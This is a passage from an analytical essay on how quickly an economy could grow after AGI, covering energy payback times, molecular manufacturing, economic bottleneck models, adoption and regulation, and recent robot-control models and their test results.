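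Equipment would become cheaper and less durable. If the economy doubles every year, it grows about a billionfold over a machine's 30-year life, so the machine is a negligible part of the capital stock for nearly all that time. Building two cheap machines that wear out quickly would make more sense than building one durable one. Firms would also use more labour and less machinery, because robots and computing could do a worker's job for about 8 per cent of the present wage.

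American input-output tables go back to 1947, so Binder can test this last idea against history. A 1947 steel mill might have employed fifty workers where a modern one employs five, but it needed less equipment per tonne. For 97 of 398 industries, he finds goods similar enough to compare across the decades, and a computer program picks the best method from 1947, 1963, 1972, 1987 or 2017. It picks the older methods mostly for heavy industry and the 1987 methods for most machinery.

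| Methods, with fast construction | Growth rate per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 methods without facilities for people | 0.88 | 9.5 months |
| Also better management, shorter-lived equipment and more labour | 1.28 | 6.5 months |
| Best methods from five different years, with similar savings | 1.69 to 1.84 | about 5 months |

Binder's central estimate is a doubling time of 4 to 8 months if owners reinvest everything, or roughly 8 to 16 months if they reinvest half. He is much less sure of the gains from management, cheaper equipment and extra labour than of those from removing offices. Some of the historical comparisons use inflation-adjusted sales instead of tonnes.

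These figures also assume an economy that burns fossil fuels. In a version of the leaner model without construction delays, switching to electricity from today's solar panels lengthens the doubling time from about 7 months to 17. Without better energy technology, an economy that avoided fossil fuels would lose more from the switch than it gained from all the leaner methods in the table.

Construction delays hold back growth more as growth speeds up. If each unit of equipment can produce two new units a year, and each new unit takes half a year to install, output doubles every 7.3 months. Making the equipment ten times as productive shortens the doubling time only to 2.4 months. Doubling every week with the same delay would require equipment more than a billion times as productive. Weekly doubling therefore requires factories that robots can build in days, however productive the machines inside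 are. Binder concludes that existing and historical methods can't push growth much beyond his range, so anything faster depends on new technology.

### How quickly a power system could repay its energy

In the fourth part of the series, Binder looks for a physical limit on growth. Every factory and machine takes energy to build, so an economy can't grow faster than its power supply can reproduce itself. The energy payback time is how long a power system takes to generate the energy used to make it. A solar panel that takes 100 megajoules to make and generates 10 megajoules a day has a payback time of ten days. An economy powered by such panels can't grow faster than 10% a day, doubling about once a week, even if energy is the only constraint.

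With today's solar technology, the electricity industry would take about 1.6 years to generate the electricity needed to replace its own equipment, including the electricity its suppliers use. Much of that electricity goes into making the equipment durable, because manufacturers build panels to survive 25 years outdoors. In his interview with Moorhouse, Binder discusses why a fast-growing economy would want cheap, disposable infrastructure instead.

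His design is a plastic film that robots would unroll over the ground and pin down with steel staples. It weighs about 100 grams per square metre and needs to last only a year. The light-absorbing layers are made of perovskites, a family of crystals that work at half a thousandth of a millimetre thick. A square metre takes 4.1 megajoules to make and averages about 40 watts over day and night, so it generates the energy used to make it in about 28 hours.

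The film needs the rest of a grid to be useful. Adding converters, iron-based batteries for the night and a 1,000 km transmission line raises the energy payback time to 10.4 days. This would fall to 3.4 days if factories could make every material with the least energy that thermodynamics allows.

The factories that make the grid also take energy to build. When growth is slow, they have decades to repay it. When growth is fast, most of them are new and have made little so far, so each unit of output carries more of their cost. Binder's figures for this design give the equation

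10.4*g* + 154*g*² = 1

where *g* is growth per day. The first term is the energy used to make the grid, and the second is the energy used to build the factories. The solution is *g* = 0.054, or a doubling time of 13 days. Allowing for processing and construction delays raises it to 16 days. Across his four designs, doubling takes from about ten days to a month, even if materials spend twelve days in transit between each production step and the next.

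Binder had an AI model, Claude, estimate the lightest plant that could perform each of 36 production steps, and real plants are heavier. A modern aluminium industry takes 38 days to process as much energy as went into building it, compared with 16 days for the design. But even if every factory took three times as much energy to build, the doubling time before delays would rise only from 13 days to about 19. The untested components are a bigger concern. Researchers have shown the battery's catalyst working for only hundreds of hours, and nobody yet makes the film's two-layer perovskite cells on a large scale.

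The calculation shows only that energy wouldn't prevent doublings every few weeks. If other industries stayed as they are today, free and unlimited energy would only cut the doubling time from about 7 months to 5.5, because machine tools and steel would then limit growth. Binder thinks mining and smelting could speed up enough. He is less sure about robots, vehicles and chips, whose long supply chains are hard to analyse from physical principles.

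Such growth also couldn't last long on Earth. The world uses about 18 terawatts of power, and covering all its land with the film would supply about 6,000. That allows only eight doublings, or about two months of growth at one a week. The learning-curve example needed nine doublings to reach a six-week pace, so an economy that started at today's size and kept using as much energy per unit of output would run out of land first. A robot economy that started small could double more times. Iodine and caesium reserves would run short at about 100 terawatts, but seawater contains more iodine and engineers could probably design cells without caesium.

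### What bacteria, flies and rats show

Living things are the best evidence that a system can copy itself quickly. The bacterium *E. coli* divides about every 20 minutes in a rich broth. The fastest-growing algae, which live on sunlight, double every couple of hours. A fruit fly population with plenty of food doubles its total mass in a few days, and a well-fed rat population doubles in several weeks.

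These cases show that complicated things don't have to take years to reproduce. A rat has good senses, strong muscles and nimble paws, and it grows all of them at body temperature from common elements. A population of capable robots that doubles in weeks is therefore physically possible, at least if the robots are made of biological tissue.

But flies and rats eat sugars, fats and proteins that plants or yeasts have already made, much as a robot factory might assemble parts that another factory delivers. The full cycle from raw materials has to include growing that food. This objection doesn't apply to algae or to duckweed, a small floating plant that doubles in about two days from light, water and dissolved minerals. But neither can smelt metal, carry heavy loads or send power over long distances, and Binder concludes that nothing like algae could run an industrial economy.

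Small size explains part of the speed. An engineer who commented on Binder's series estimated that most industrial processes run *N* times faster when the equipment is *N* times smaller. A cutting tool that moves at the same speed crosses a part one-fifth as long in one-fifth of the time, and the smaller machine also has less material to replace. Ovens and electric motors are among the exceptions. He calculated that a self-copying machine shop at one-fifth of normal size would double in about five weeks. The small machines would multiply first and build full-sized ones later. He calls his analysis crude, and it doesn't show that such a shop could make its own chips and bearings.

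Another proposal, from a reader of Forethought's analysis, is to breed huge numbers of fly-like organisms, then merge them through metamorphosis into large biological robots that could build ordinary mines and factories. But insect metamorphosis rebuilds one animal's body, and no known insect combines thousands of bodies into a larger one. A superintelligence would have to invent that step and a way to control the result. Evolution shows that fast replicators can exist, but it took billions of years to produce them and doesn't show how to make one that does industrial work.

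### Molecular manufacturing

The fastest forecasts assume technology that combines the speed of biology with the strength of engineering materials. K. Eric Drexler, an American engineer, proposed such technology in *Engines of Creation* (1986) and worked out the physics in *Nanosystems* (1992). He imagined machines called assemblers, with arms about a ten-thousandth of a millimetre long. The arms would hold reactive molecules and press them together at chosen points, instead of letting them collide at random as chemists ordinarily do. Assemblers could then build hard materials such as diamond a few atoms at a time.

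A single assembler would be far too slow for bulk production. At a billion atoms a second, it would need about 19 million years to place the roughly 6 × 10²³ atoms in 12 grams of carbon. Drexler's proposal therefore depends on huge numbers of assemblers working in parallel, and the quickest way to get them is to have assemblers build more assemblers. *Nanosystems* describes a desktop factory weighing about a kilogram that could make its own weight in products in about an hour.

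Richard Smalley, who shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for discovering a new form of carbon, argued in *Scientific American* in 2001 that assemblers could never work. He said they would have "fat fingers". A chemical reaction involves perhaps a dozen nearby atoms, and an assembler would need an arm to control each one. The arms are also made of atoms, so they wouldn't all fit. He also said assemblers would have "sticky fingers", because an atom that bonded to an arm might not come off where the designer wanted.

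Drexler and several colleagues replied that nobody had proposed a separate finger for every atom. The ribosome, the part of a cell that makes proteins, joins molecules in a precise order by holding them close together in the right position. In a 2003 exchange with Drexler in *Chemical & Engineering News*, Smalley accepted that something like an enzyme or ribosome could do precise chemistry. But he argued that enzymes work in water, and that a system that depended on them could make only the kinds of material found in living things, which leaves out steel and silicon chips.

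Drexler answered that his factories would contain no enzymes or living cells. Rigid, computer-directed arms would bring reactive molecules together without any liquid. Smalley replied that pushing two molecules together doesn't make them react as intended, because the surrounding atoms also have to move in the right way.

Drexler had the stronger argument about fingers, because every living cell contains a counterexample to Smalley's claim. Smalley also overstated enzymes' need for water, as chemists had known since the 1980s that some work in almost dry solvents. His case was stronger on hard materials, because Drexler had calculations but no working device. The US National Research Council reviewed the field in 2006 and concluded that nobody could reliably predict how fast, accurate or efficient molecular manufacturing would eventually be.

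Experimenters have since achieved several parts of the idea separately. In 2003, a group at Osaka University used the tip of a microscope to mechanically pull a single silicon atom out of a surface and put one back. Five years later, researchers in Japan took more than an hour to arrange a dozen atoms into the letters "Si" at room temperature. Both results count against the claim that mechanical control of hard materials is impossible, but the methods are far too slow for manufacturing.

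Machines that work in solution have come further. David Leigh's group reported in 2013 that a ring-shaped molecule could travel along a thread, pick up three amino acids in order and join them into a chain. The process took about 36 hours, whereas a bacterial ribosome adds about 15 to 20 amino acids a second. In 2023, Feng Zhou, Paul Chaikin and colleagues described a robot about 100 nanometres across, built from DNA, that grips parts, aligns them for welding and releases the product. It can also copy itself, but the researchers supply ready-made pieces of DNA and drive each step by changing the temperature and shining ultraviolet light. It is still far from reproducing from raw materials.

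Protein design has advanced fastest. David Baker shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for designing new proteins by computer. In 1981 Drexler named engineered proteins as a first step towards molecular machines, and AI now helps researchers design them. No one has demonstrated the next step, which is to use soft machines that work in water to build hard ones that work outside it.

A working nanofactory would also need a lot of power. If its products took 20 megajoules per kilogram to make, a factory that produced a kilogram an hour would use 5.6 kilowatts, the average output of about 140 square metres of Binder's solar film. Its owner would have to make that much film again before a second factory could run at full speed, so an economy would take longer to double than the hour Drexler's factory takes to produce its own weight. Binder thinks that nanotechnology would still take weeks to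 double if it stored power overnight and sent it long distances. If it could do everything locally, he can't rule out a doubling time of several days.

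## The case that bottlenecks and slow adoption would hold change back

If robots could build a house in a day but a town's only inspector could approve just ten houses a month, the town would get ten new houses a month no matter how many robots it bought. On the bottleneck view, slow steps like this inspection would limit much of the economy after AGI.

Some economists say that output depends on its scarcest inputs, so a few slow tasks can hold back an economy that has automated all the others. Other researchers say that people and organisations take years to adopt even a very useful technology, and sometimes refuse it.

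### What a few slow tasks do to total output

A bottleneck task is essential to output and stays slow or still needs people after machines take over the other tasks. How much it holds back output depends on the *elasticity of substitution*, which measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. At an elasticity of zero, tasks have to be combined in fixed proportions, like wheels and car bodies. If the elasticity is below one, the case Jones and Tonetti study, output stays finite even if some tasks become infinitely productive.

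At an elasticity of 0.5, with all tasks equally important, the formula is simple. Total output is 1 divided by the average of 1/*x*, where *x* is how much of each task gets done and every *x* starts at 1. If AI makes half the tasks 1,000 times more productive, output becomes

1 ÷ (0.5/1000 + 0.5) = 2.0

times what it was. If AI does the same for 95 per cent of tasks, output becomes

1 ÷ (0.95/1000 + 0.05) = 19.6

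times what it was. A thousandfold improvement in nearly everything has raised output only about twentyfold, because the last 5 per cent of tasks haven't improved.

This calculation keeps every worker in the same job, although most would have little left to do. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, work out what happens if they move to the tasks that machines can't do. If people must still do a fraction *f* of tasks and the rest become infinitely productive, output at this elasticity rises 1/*f* times when workers stay put and 1/*f*² times when they move. With a thousandfold improvement instead of an infinite one, the results are:

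| Share of tasks improved 1,000-fold | Rise in output, workers stay | Rise in output, workers move |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times | 3.8 times |
| 80% | 5 times | 20 times |
| 95% | 20 times | 156 times |
| 99% | 91 times | 586 times |
| 100% | 1,000 times | 1,000 times |

Moving workers to the remaining tasks weakens the bottleneck argument a great deal, but only if they can do those tasks. An office worker can't quickly become an expert in repairing turbines, though the AI coaching that Forethought describes would shorten the training. Moving people also doesn't relieve bottlenecks other than labour, such as a scarce mineral or a safety test that has to run for a year.

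The right elasticity is uncertain too. Erdil and Besiroglu cite estimates of 0.45 to 0.87 for how easily machines replace workers in the US economy, which would make 0.5 a fairly pessimistic choice. But those estimates cover the whole economy. A factory that runs out of bearings can't make up for them with extra paint, so its elasticity may be close to zero, at least until engineers redesign the product. At zero, automating 95 per cent of tasks adds nothing to output if workers stay in their old tasks, but raises it about twentyfold if they move to the remaining ones, the same limit that Binder gives.

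Even if bottlenecks limited the economy to a twentyfold rise, it could still grow quickly. It would grow by 35 per cent a year if the rise took ten years, and by about 8 per cent a year if it took forty. The bottleneck argument therefore also depends on the claim that automation itself will spread slowly.

### Restrepo's model and the problem of physical work

In *We Won't be Missed* (2025), the economist Pascual Restrepo models an economy with AGI. He calls work a bottleneck if output can't keep growing unless that work also grows or becomes infinitely valuable. His examples include producing energy, moving goods, maintaining infrastructure and doing science. All other work is "supplementary", and may include the arts, hospitality and customer support. For example, an economy can grow indefinitely with a fixed number of restaurants.

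Restrepo defines AGI as knowing how to do every kind of work with a finite amount of computing. He then shows that the economy will eventually automate every bottleneck. It would be wasteful to keep adding computing to tasks that already have plenty while an essential task stood still. Leaving out any supplementary work that stays human, output ends up as

*Y* = *A*(*Q* + *H*)

where *Q* is the stock of computing, *H* is the computing it would take to replace all human workers, and *A* is how much output a unit of computing produces. As *Q* grows, *H* becomes negligible and output grows as fast as computing does.

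Although the model is about bottlenecks, it doesn't predict slow growth. Growth depends on how fast *Q* can grow, which Restrepo takes as given. For physical work, he counts energy as part of *Q* and assumes that computers will have machines to control. If AI also does research, output grows somewhat faster than computing, but growth doesn't become explosive.

Thompson, who studies the economics of computing, and co-authors Lashkari and Maghzian question in *Discussion* (2025) whether *Q* would grow fast enough. They point out that the performance per dollar of ordinary processors improved by 48 per cent a year from 1994 to 2004 but by only 8 per cent a year from 2008 to 2013. Graphics chips have kept improving for longer, but face the same physical limits. The model also leaves out inputs that AI can't replace, such as scarce materials, space and energy, which could restrict growth. But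 they also argue that an economy might not have to automate everything, as long as the tasks it did automate were enough to sustain growth by themselves.

*Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (Bara, 2025) distinguishes mental tasks from physical ones. Moravec's paradox is that some things people do without effort, such as walking and grasping, are hard to automate. Bara assumes that physical tasks need far more computing than mental ones, and that some may be impossible to automate. In his numerical example, where computing grows by about 22 per cent a year, machines can take over the mental work after 11.5 years and the physical work after 92.

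The 92-year figure appears to come from a unit error. Bara cites an estimate that the world's AI chips can do about 10²² operations a second, but uses 10²² operations a year in the example. Correcting this shortens the wait for physical automation to about 6 years. The example also includes only half a million workers. With 50 million, the corrected wait is about 29 years, or 8 if computing power doubles every year.

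Computing may not be the main obstacle for robots, since they also need training data and good hands. Under the fairly generous assumptions in Bara's equations, output would grow at half the rate of computing if people always had to do the physical half of the work. In the example, that is about 10 per cent a year, which is very fast by historical standards but means output would double every seven years instead of every year.

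### Why Acemoglu's estimate is so low

Daron Acemoglu, a Nobel laureate in economics, reaches a much lower figure by asking what AI will do to today's jobs. Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, multiplies the share of tasks that AI affects by the average saving on each. He takes about a fifth of tasks to be exposed to AI, and expects firms to find it worthwhile to automate roughly a quarter of those within ten years. That comes to about 5 per cent of all tasks. With a saving of around 15 per cent on each, productivity rises by about 0.7 per cent over the whole decade. Firms would also invest more, so the gain in GDP is slightly larger, at 1.1 to 1.6 per cent according to MIT's *What do we know about the economics of AI?*

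Multiplying the share of tasks AI affects by the average cost saving on those tasks works well for estimating the rise in output from small changes, but not from AGI. If AI cut the cost of every task by nine-tenths, this method would give a rise of only 90 per cent, but the same resources would produce ten times as much.

Acemoglu's estimate also uses narrow inputs. Marginal Revolution's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) objects that it leaves out gains from better science because they might arrive after his ten-year window. Binder complains that it in effect assumes AI will stay at its 2023 abilities. Other economists get higher figures with different assumptions about today's kind of AI. Apollo Academy's *Academic studies inconclusive about the impact of AI on productivity* (2026) lists estimates of 2 to 6 per cent from Aghion and Bunel and 6 to 12 per cent from Bergeaud, both over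 10 to 20 years. These are still far below a doubling, but they don't forecast what would happen if AI could do nearly all work.

Acemoglu's point that firms automate only what pays also applies to AGI. Thompson and colleagues cite a study of tasks that computer vision could already do, such as checking products for defects. For some of these tasks, people would remain cheaper for decades even if the cost of automation halved every year. But the study's cost estimates were for systems that engineers have to tailor to each workplace. An AI that learned a new job as a person does would avoid much of that expense, so the finding is weaker evidence about AGI than about present systems.

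### Would the bottlenecks be in heavy industry?

Many of the usual examples of bottlenecks are services, such as medicine, teaching and restaurants. If these stay slow while manufactured goods become cheap, people will spend a growing share of their income on services, and GDP may grow slowly. Binder replies that heavy industry doesn't need these services. Mines, smelters, power stations and machine shops mostly supply one another, and a robot workforce needs no doctors or babysitters. These industries could double in size many times while the number of restaurants stayed the same.

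The argument is strong for anyone concerned with military power or AI takeover, because both depend more on physical output than on GDP. But it applies only to bottlenecks outside the circuit. Rare skills in chip manufacturing, components with a single supplier, and land for new smelters are all inside it, and in most countries building on that land requires permission.

Past growth inside the circuit has been much slower than Binder's estimate. An engineer's forum post, *Does a need for broad automation really place a speed limit*, notes that South Korea's stock of physical capital grew by about 13 per cent a year at the peak of its boom, and China's electricity output by about 14 per cent a year from 2004 to 2007. At those rates, both would double every five or six years. The engineer doesn't think these rates are an upper limit, because much of the cost of complicated equipment is skilled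 labour. An MRI scanner costs over $1 million largely because specialists build small numbers of both the scanners and the machines that make their magnets. If skilled labour were free, such equipment could become far cheaper. The engineer got the breakdown of the scanner's cost from an AI model and didn't trust its exact figures, but the general point agrees with Binder's tables.

Erdil and Besiroglu examine nine objections to explosive growth (30 per cent a year or more). They judge how likely each is to prevent it if AI can do most human work:

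| Objection | Would it prevent explosive growth? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Regulation | Unlikely | Huge gains make bans hard to sustain |
| Shortages of land, energy or capital | Unlikely | Room for output to grow about 100-fold |
| Slow automation | Unlikely | The last tasks automated add the most |
| AI that can't be trusted | Unlikely | Would have to keep many tasks human |
| Official statistics miss the growth | Unlikely | Past errors have been fairly small |
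| Research gets too hard | Very unlikely | More AI workers could be enough |
| People prefer human-made goods | Very unlikely | Affects perhaps 5 to 10% of tasks |
| Earlier inventions didn't speed up growth | Very unlikely | None could replace workers in general |
| Laws of physics | Very unlikely | The limits are still far away |

Even if each obstacle is unlikely to prevent explosive growth, the chance that at least one does can be high. Suppose, for illustration, that each "unlikely" obstacle has a 15 per cent chance of preventing it and each "very unlikely" one has a 5 per cent chance. If the obstacles were independent, the chance that at least one would prevent it would be 64 per cent. Erdil and Besiroglu argue that they aren't independent, because an AI clever enough to get round one bottleneck would probably get round others. They conclude that explosive growth this century is about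 as likely as not once AI can automate nearly everything.

That forecast is weaker than the automation view. Growth of 30 per cent a year means doubling every 2.6 years, and under the forecast it could begin as late as 2100. Someone could accept the forecast and still think yearly doubling soon after AGI is improbable.

Erdil and Besiroglu's argument about slow automation deserves the most weight. In the table of task shares above, going from 50 to 80 per cent automation adds little compared with going from 95 to 99 per cent. If automation advanced at a steady pace, growth would look disappointing for years and then become very fast. Slow early growth would therefore be poor evidence that growth would stay slow. But the argument assumes that the last tasks get automated, and Erdil and Besiroglu call slow progress in general-purpose robotics one of the more compelling reasons why explosive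 growth might not happen.

### AI as a normal technology

The best-known institutional argument comes from Narayanan and his Princeton colleague Sayash Kapoor, both computer scientists. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* reports that they expect AI to transform the economy over decades. They argue that a new method has to pass through several stages before it changes anything, and that each stage has its own speed limit.

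Jotwell, a journal of legal scholarship reviews, illustrates the stages with law firms. Training a better language model is *invention*, building a legal research tool with it is *innovation*, and getting law firms everywhere to use the tool is *diffusion*. Invention can be fast while diffusion is very slow, because firms have to retrain staff, change how they charge clients and decide who is responsible for mistakes. Narayanan compares this to factories, which had to reorganise before they gained much from electricity.

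Slow adoption can also slow invention. Narayanan argues that developers have already used most of what AI can learn from the internet, so it now has to learn by doing. Self-driving cars need experience on real roads, but regulators and companies let them gain it only gradually, which is partly why the technology took decades. The same limit would apply to surgical robots, but it should be weaker in a fenced-off factory or mine, where a mistake is more likely to damage equipment than to kill a bystander.

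In a later guide on their website, AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor extend their argument to AI that improves itself, so it doesn't depend on AI remaining weak. They argue that benefits and risks arise when someone deploys a system, and that many of the limits on its power are, and should be, outside the system. If an AI designed a perfect chemical plant, building it would still require a site, money and a licence.

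Generative AI is widely used, but its measured effects are still small. According to Narayanan's slides, 40 per cent of US adults use it, but for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours. If AI makes those hours a quarter more productive, the overall gain is less than 1 per cent. A later survey by the economists Bick, Blandin and Deming found that the share of working hours rose from 4.1 per cent in November 2024 to 5.7 per cent in August 2025. At that pace it would double about every year and a half and reach half of all working hours by about 2030, although adoption usually slows as a technology spreads.

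Using AI for an hour of work also doesn't automate the whole hour, because someone still has to decide what to build and check the result. A commenter on the engineer's post cites Google's claims that AI generates 30 per cent of the company's code and that its programmers work only about 10 per cent faster.

Binder thinks AGI would spread differently, like a wave of skilled workers entering the economy. A company has to reorganise itself around a steam engine, but it can give a skilled worker a task on the first day. He also notes that people have taken up generative AI faster than they did the personal computer or the internet. His argument is a good reason to expect faster adoption in offices, but it applies less well to a steelworks, which can't use a robot until someone has built and installed it. New firms could avoid reorganisation by designing factories for robots from the start, but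 they would still have to build the factories.

In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, the critic oliviahelens accepts that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first but denies that this makes AI normal. The point is fair, because exponential growth also starts slowly. An automated sector that started at a thousandth of the economy and doubled every year would barely show up in national statistics for several years.

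### Permits, liability and refusal

Some delays come from people who understand a technology but object to it. A new factory may need planning permission, environmental approval and a connection to the grid, and neighbours can challenge many of these in court. Liability also causes delay. If a robot crane kills someone, a court has to decide whether the owner, the maker or the AI developer pays. Insurers may charge a lot, or refuse cover, until they have years of accident records.

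Data centres already face this kind of resistance. According to Data Center Watch, which tracks local campaigns in the United States, opponents had blocked $18 billion of projects and delayed another $46 billion by March 2025. It counted a further $98 billion blocked or delayed over roughly the next three months. Noise, water use and electricity bills are common complaints, and a tenfold increase in factories and power lines would affect many more people.

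Workers can also refuse automation. Dockworkers on the US East and Gulf coasts ratified a contract in February 2025 that keeps fully automated terminals out of their ports until 2030. A small group at a port can hold up many industries.

National governments can act much faster than planning boards. Binder mentions that the US government put export controls on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 within days of its release, but the controls were temporary. Developers also sometimes restrain themselves, as Anthropic did when it delayed training its next model. A serious accident could make such measures stricter and longer-lasting. Erdil and Besiroglu accept that visible failures could frighten people into action.

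### Whether competition defeats restraint

Binder answers that a ban has to hold everywhere to work. If one US state keeps robots out, factories will go to another state. If the United States bans them and China doesn't, China will soon have a much larger industrial base. Even if both banned them, they would have to stop every other country from importing robots and AI, and the temptation to import them would grow with the profits.

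Erdil and Besiroglu's main historical example is Britain's attempt to keep its textile machinery to itself. From the 1780s to the 1840s, Britain restricted the export of machines and the emigration of skilled workers, but people smuggled out machinery and blueprints. This is good evidence that a country can't easily keep a profitable technology from its rivals. It is weaker evidence on whether countries can agree not to use such a technology, because Britain was industrialising as fast as it could.

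Erdil and Besiroglu consider nuclear arms control a better comparison for restrictions on AI than nuclear power. Many countries have restricted nuclear power because the economic gain seemed modest and alternatives existed. Arms control has slowed the spread of nuclear weapons but not stopped it, because the weapons offer a large military advantage. AI would offer both wealth and military advantage. Erdil and Besiroglu also expect a ban on training AI to become harder to enforce, because better algorithms keep reducing the computing power needed. By one estimate, algorithms for recognising images double in efficiency every nine months.

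A treaty limiting automated heavy industry would be easier to verify than one limiting AI research, though governments would still have to want it. An automated steelworks is large and visible from space, and it can't operate without power lines and deliveries of ore.

Competition would also take time to have this effect. In Binder's model of the transition, energy output takes about four years to double. If one country refused to automate and grew by 3 per cent a year, a rival that started at the same size and doubled in those four years would then be about 1.8 times as large. If the rival then doubled every two years, it would be just over six times as large after eight. Several elections could pass before the disadvantage of refusing became obvious to voters, although military planners would notice earlier.

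In their Forethought podcast, Davidson and MacAskill discuss whether authoritarian states might have a structural advantage, and whether such a state could lose the race to AGI but still win the industrial race. These states might have an advantage because they can seize land, ignore local objections and hold down consumption so that more output goes into new factories.

Authoritarian governments also have familiar disadvantages. Officials who fear punishment report false figures, and a ruler may distrust any group that controls a robot workforce. AI might reduce false reporting by monitoring factories directly. A reader of Forethought's newsletter argued that a superintelligence could do the calculations that market prices now do, but would find it much harder to learn what people want. That would matter less to a government that mainly wanted steel and drones. Democracies have also suspended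 their usual procedures in wartime, so they could narrow the gap once they felt threatened. Authoritarian governments therefore seem to have a real advantage at the start of a build-up, but it could be temporary.

### Telling delay from prevention

Binder argues that slow adoption can delay the industrial explosion but can't stop it. Since nobody knows whether AGI will arrive in 2030 or 2050, he calls a few years of diffusion a "rounding error". That is reasonable when estimating the date of the explosion, but not when estimating how long after AGI it would come. A ten-year delay would give governments time to write treaties and rivals time to catch up, even if output eventually grew just as fast.

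Today's adoption figures can't show whether opposition would stop the build-up or move it elsewhere, because current AI still needs people to direct and check it. The fate of blocked projects would be better evidence. Opposition is moving the build-up if companies build most of those projects elsewhere within a year or two, and stopping it if total construction falls in every region that could host it. The same test applies to national bans, which would have to survive a period in which at least one other country was visibly getting richer or stronger by automating.

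The most useful measure of economic bottlenecks would be the human hours needed to make a tonne of steel or a megawatt of generating capacity, including every supplier's hours. Suppose tasks come in fixed proportions, workers can move between them, and only labour is scarce. Output can then double each time this figure halves. If the figure halved every year after AGI, the remaining human tasks would only delay growth. If it fell by 90 per cent and then stayed there for a decade, despite very high wages for the remaining work, output would level off at about ten times its starting level.

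## Whether AGI could run robots well enough to replace industrial labour

The human hours needed to make a tonne of steel can't fall close to zero until machines take over the manual work. Factories already own millions of robot arms that are stronger and more precise than a human arm, but nearly all repeat motions that an engineer programmed. Binder thinks that robots mainly lack a good controller, which AGI would supply. Rodney Brooks, who co-founded the company that makes the Roomba vacuum cleaner, thinks they also lack good hands and a sense of touch, and that companies are training them on the wrong data. Other roboticists are impressed by what robots can now learn but doubt that they will soon be reliable enough to work unattended.

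Remote control helps tell these explanations apart. A person operating a robot from another room has a human mind but must work through the robot's cameras and grippers. If the person can do a job this way, the robot's body is good enough and only the control is missing. If not, either the body or the remote link is inadequate.

### Why manual skill is hard for machines

In 2016 the program AlphaGo beat one of the world's best Go players, but a person had to put its stones on the board. This is an example of Moravec's paradox. *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025), by Physical Intelligence, a company that makes control models for robots, attributes the paradox mostly to missing data. People write a great deal about mathematics and chess, but nobody posts instructions for moving an arm to scrub a greasy pan, because everyone already knows how to do it and can't put it into words.

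If a shortage of training data is holding robots back, they should improve as companies record more physical work. That shortage looks like a bigger problem than the lack of computing power that Bara blames, because one of the most capable robot models has only about 5 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), far fewer than a leading language model.

### How robot-control models work

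A typical system has a slow part that plans and a fast part that drives the motors. One example is that 5-billion-parameter model, which Physical Intelligence described in *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, April 2026). Suppose someone tells the robot to clean the kitchen. A planning model uses the camera images to pick the next small step, such as "open the fridge door". Those words don't specify how to grip the handle, so another model draws a picture of how the scene should look once the step is done.

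The main model receives the instruction and the picture. About 4 billion of its parameters process images and text, and another 860 million, known as the action expert, produce a short sequence of movements. The robot carries out the start of the sequence, then takes new pictures and receives another sequence. On most of the company's robots, the motors get a new target 50 times a second.

Much of the training data comes from teleoperation, in which a person drives a robot through a task hundreds of times. The model learns to predict what the person did next. In symbols, training adjusts the model π to make the average of

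log π(*a* | *o*, *C*)

as large as possible, where *a* is the next short sequence of movements, *o* is the recent camera images and joint positions, and *C* is the instruction.

A model that imitates both good and bad recordings averages them. Ai and colleagues therefore label each recording with its speed, its mistakes and a quality score from 1 to 5, which lets the model learn even from failed attempts. When the robot is in use, they request fast, high-quality work. Robots trained without the labels, or without recordings of robots working on their own, got less done per hour at folding laundry, making espresso and building boxes.

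Robots can also practise by trial and error in simulation, where thousands of virtual copies run at once. This works well for walking and running, because rigid legs on firm ground are fairly easy to simulate. Cloth, cables and the friction between a finger and a part are much harder to simulate, and a skill learned in an inaccurate simulation often fails on a real robot. McKinsey's *Humanoid robots* reports that humanoids need billions of simulated interactions to master narrow tasks, and then generalise poorly.

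### What robots have done in tests

In September 2025 the roboticist Benjie Holson published 15 household challenges for humanoids, such as using a key and spreading peanut butter. He expected the hardest to take a year or more. Physical Intelligence completed 11 of the 15 within months, according to Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots, and they beat it*. The company's robots had two-fingered grippers and no force sensors. It trained its model separately for each task, in most cases on less than nine hours of recordings.

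Holson chose several tasks because he thought they would require force sensing or many-fingered hands. In *Pi wins humanoid olympics then Figure drops new Helix 02 brain*, he conceded that he was wrong. But he told Scientific American that the robots might fail with a different table, different lighting or a different sock. In *Benjie's Humanoid Olympics*, Holson set harder challenges, including hammering in a nail and putting a cover on a duvet. He compares current robots to a three-year-old with the patience of a computer.

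The π0.7 model is less limited to the conditions it was trained in. Ai and colleagues had it fold T-shirts with a pair of heavy industrial arms, although all its folding data came from lighter robots. It did about as well as ten expert human operators, who had an average of 375 hours' experience operating robots. The model had learned other tasks from recordings of these arms, but neither it nor the operators had folded laundry with them before, so the comparison is more informative than a success rate alone.

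Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2, released in July 2026, can control a humanoid robot's whole body. Humanoid.guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control* describes a demonstration in which the robot walks to a table, picks up a watering can and puts it in a bin on a low shelf. DeepMind's charts show that the model does fine work better with a simple gripper than with a five-fingered hand, as eesel AI's *Gemini Robotics 2* points out. The humanoid robot company Figure has released videos of its new control model, Helix 02, but a video doesn't show how often the robot failed.

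| Task | Setting | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Holson's challenges, on average | Developer's test | 52% success |
| Folding T-shirts with arms that had supplied no folding data | Developer's test | 80% success |
| Precise insertion with a gripper | Developer's test | 89.6% success |
| Ziplock bag with a five-fingered hand | Developer's test | 40% success |
| Folding laundry at a laundromat | Paid work | 92% autonomous |
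| Packing warehouse orders for a full shift | Paid work | 96.4% autonomous |

The T-shirt figure comes from The Decoder, and the laundromat figure from RoboHorizon's *Physical Intelligence AI Hits 92% Autonomy in Real-World Robot Trials* (2026).

Developers' tests are usually small. Google DeepMind's (2026) model card for a smaller version of its model reports success rates of 53.3 and 75.6 per cent on two robots introduced late in the model's training. Every success rate in that comparison is a whole multiple of 1/45, which suggests a few dozen trials per score. With 45 trials, a measured rate of 75.6 per cent is consistent with a true rate from about 61 to 86 per cent.

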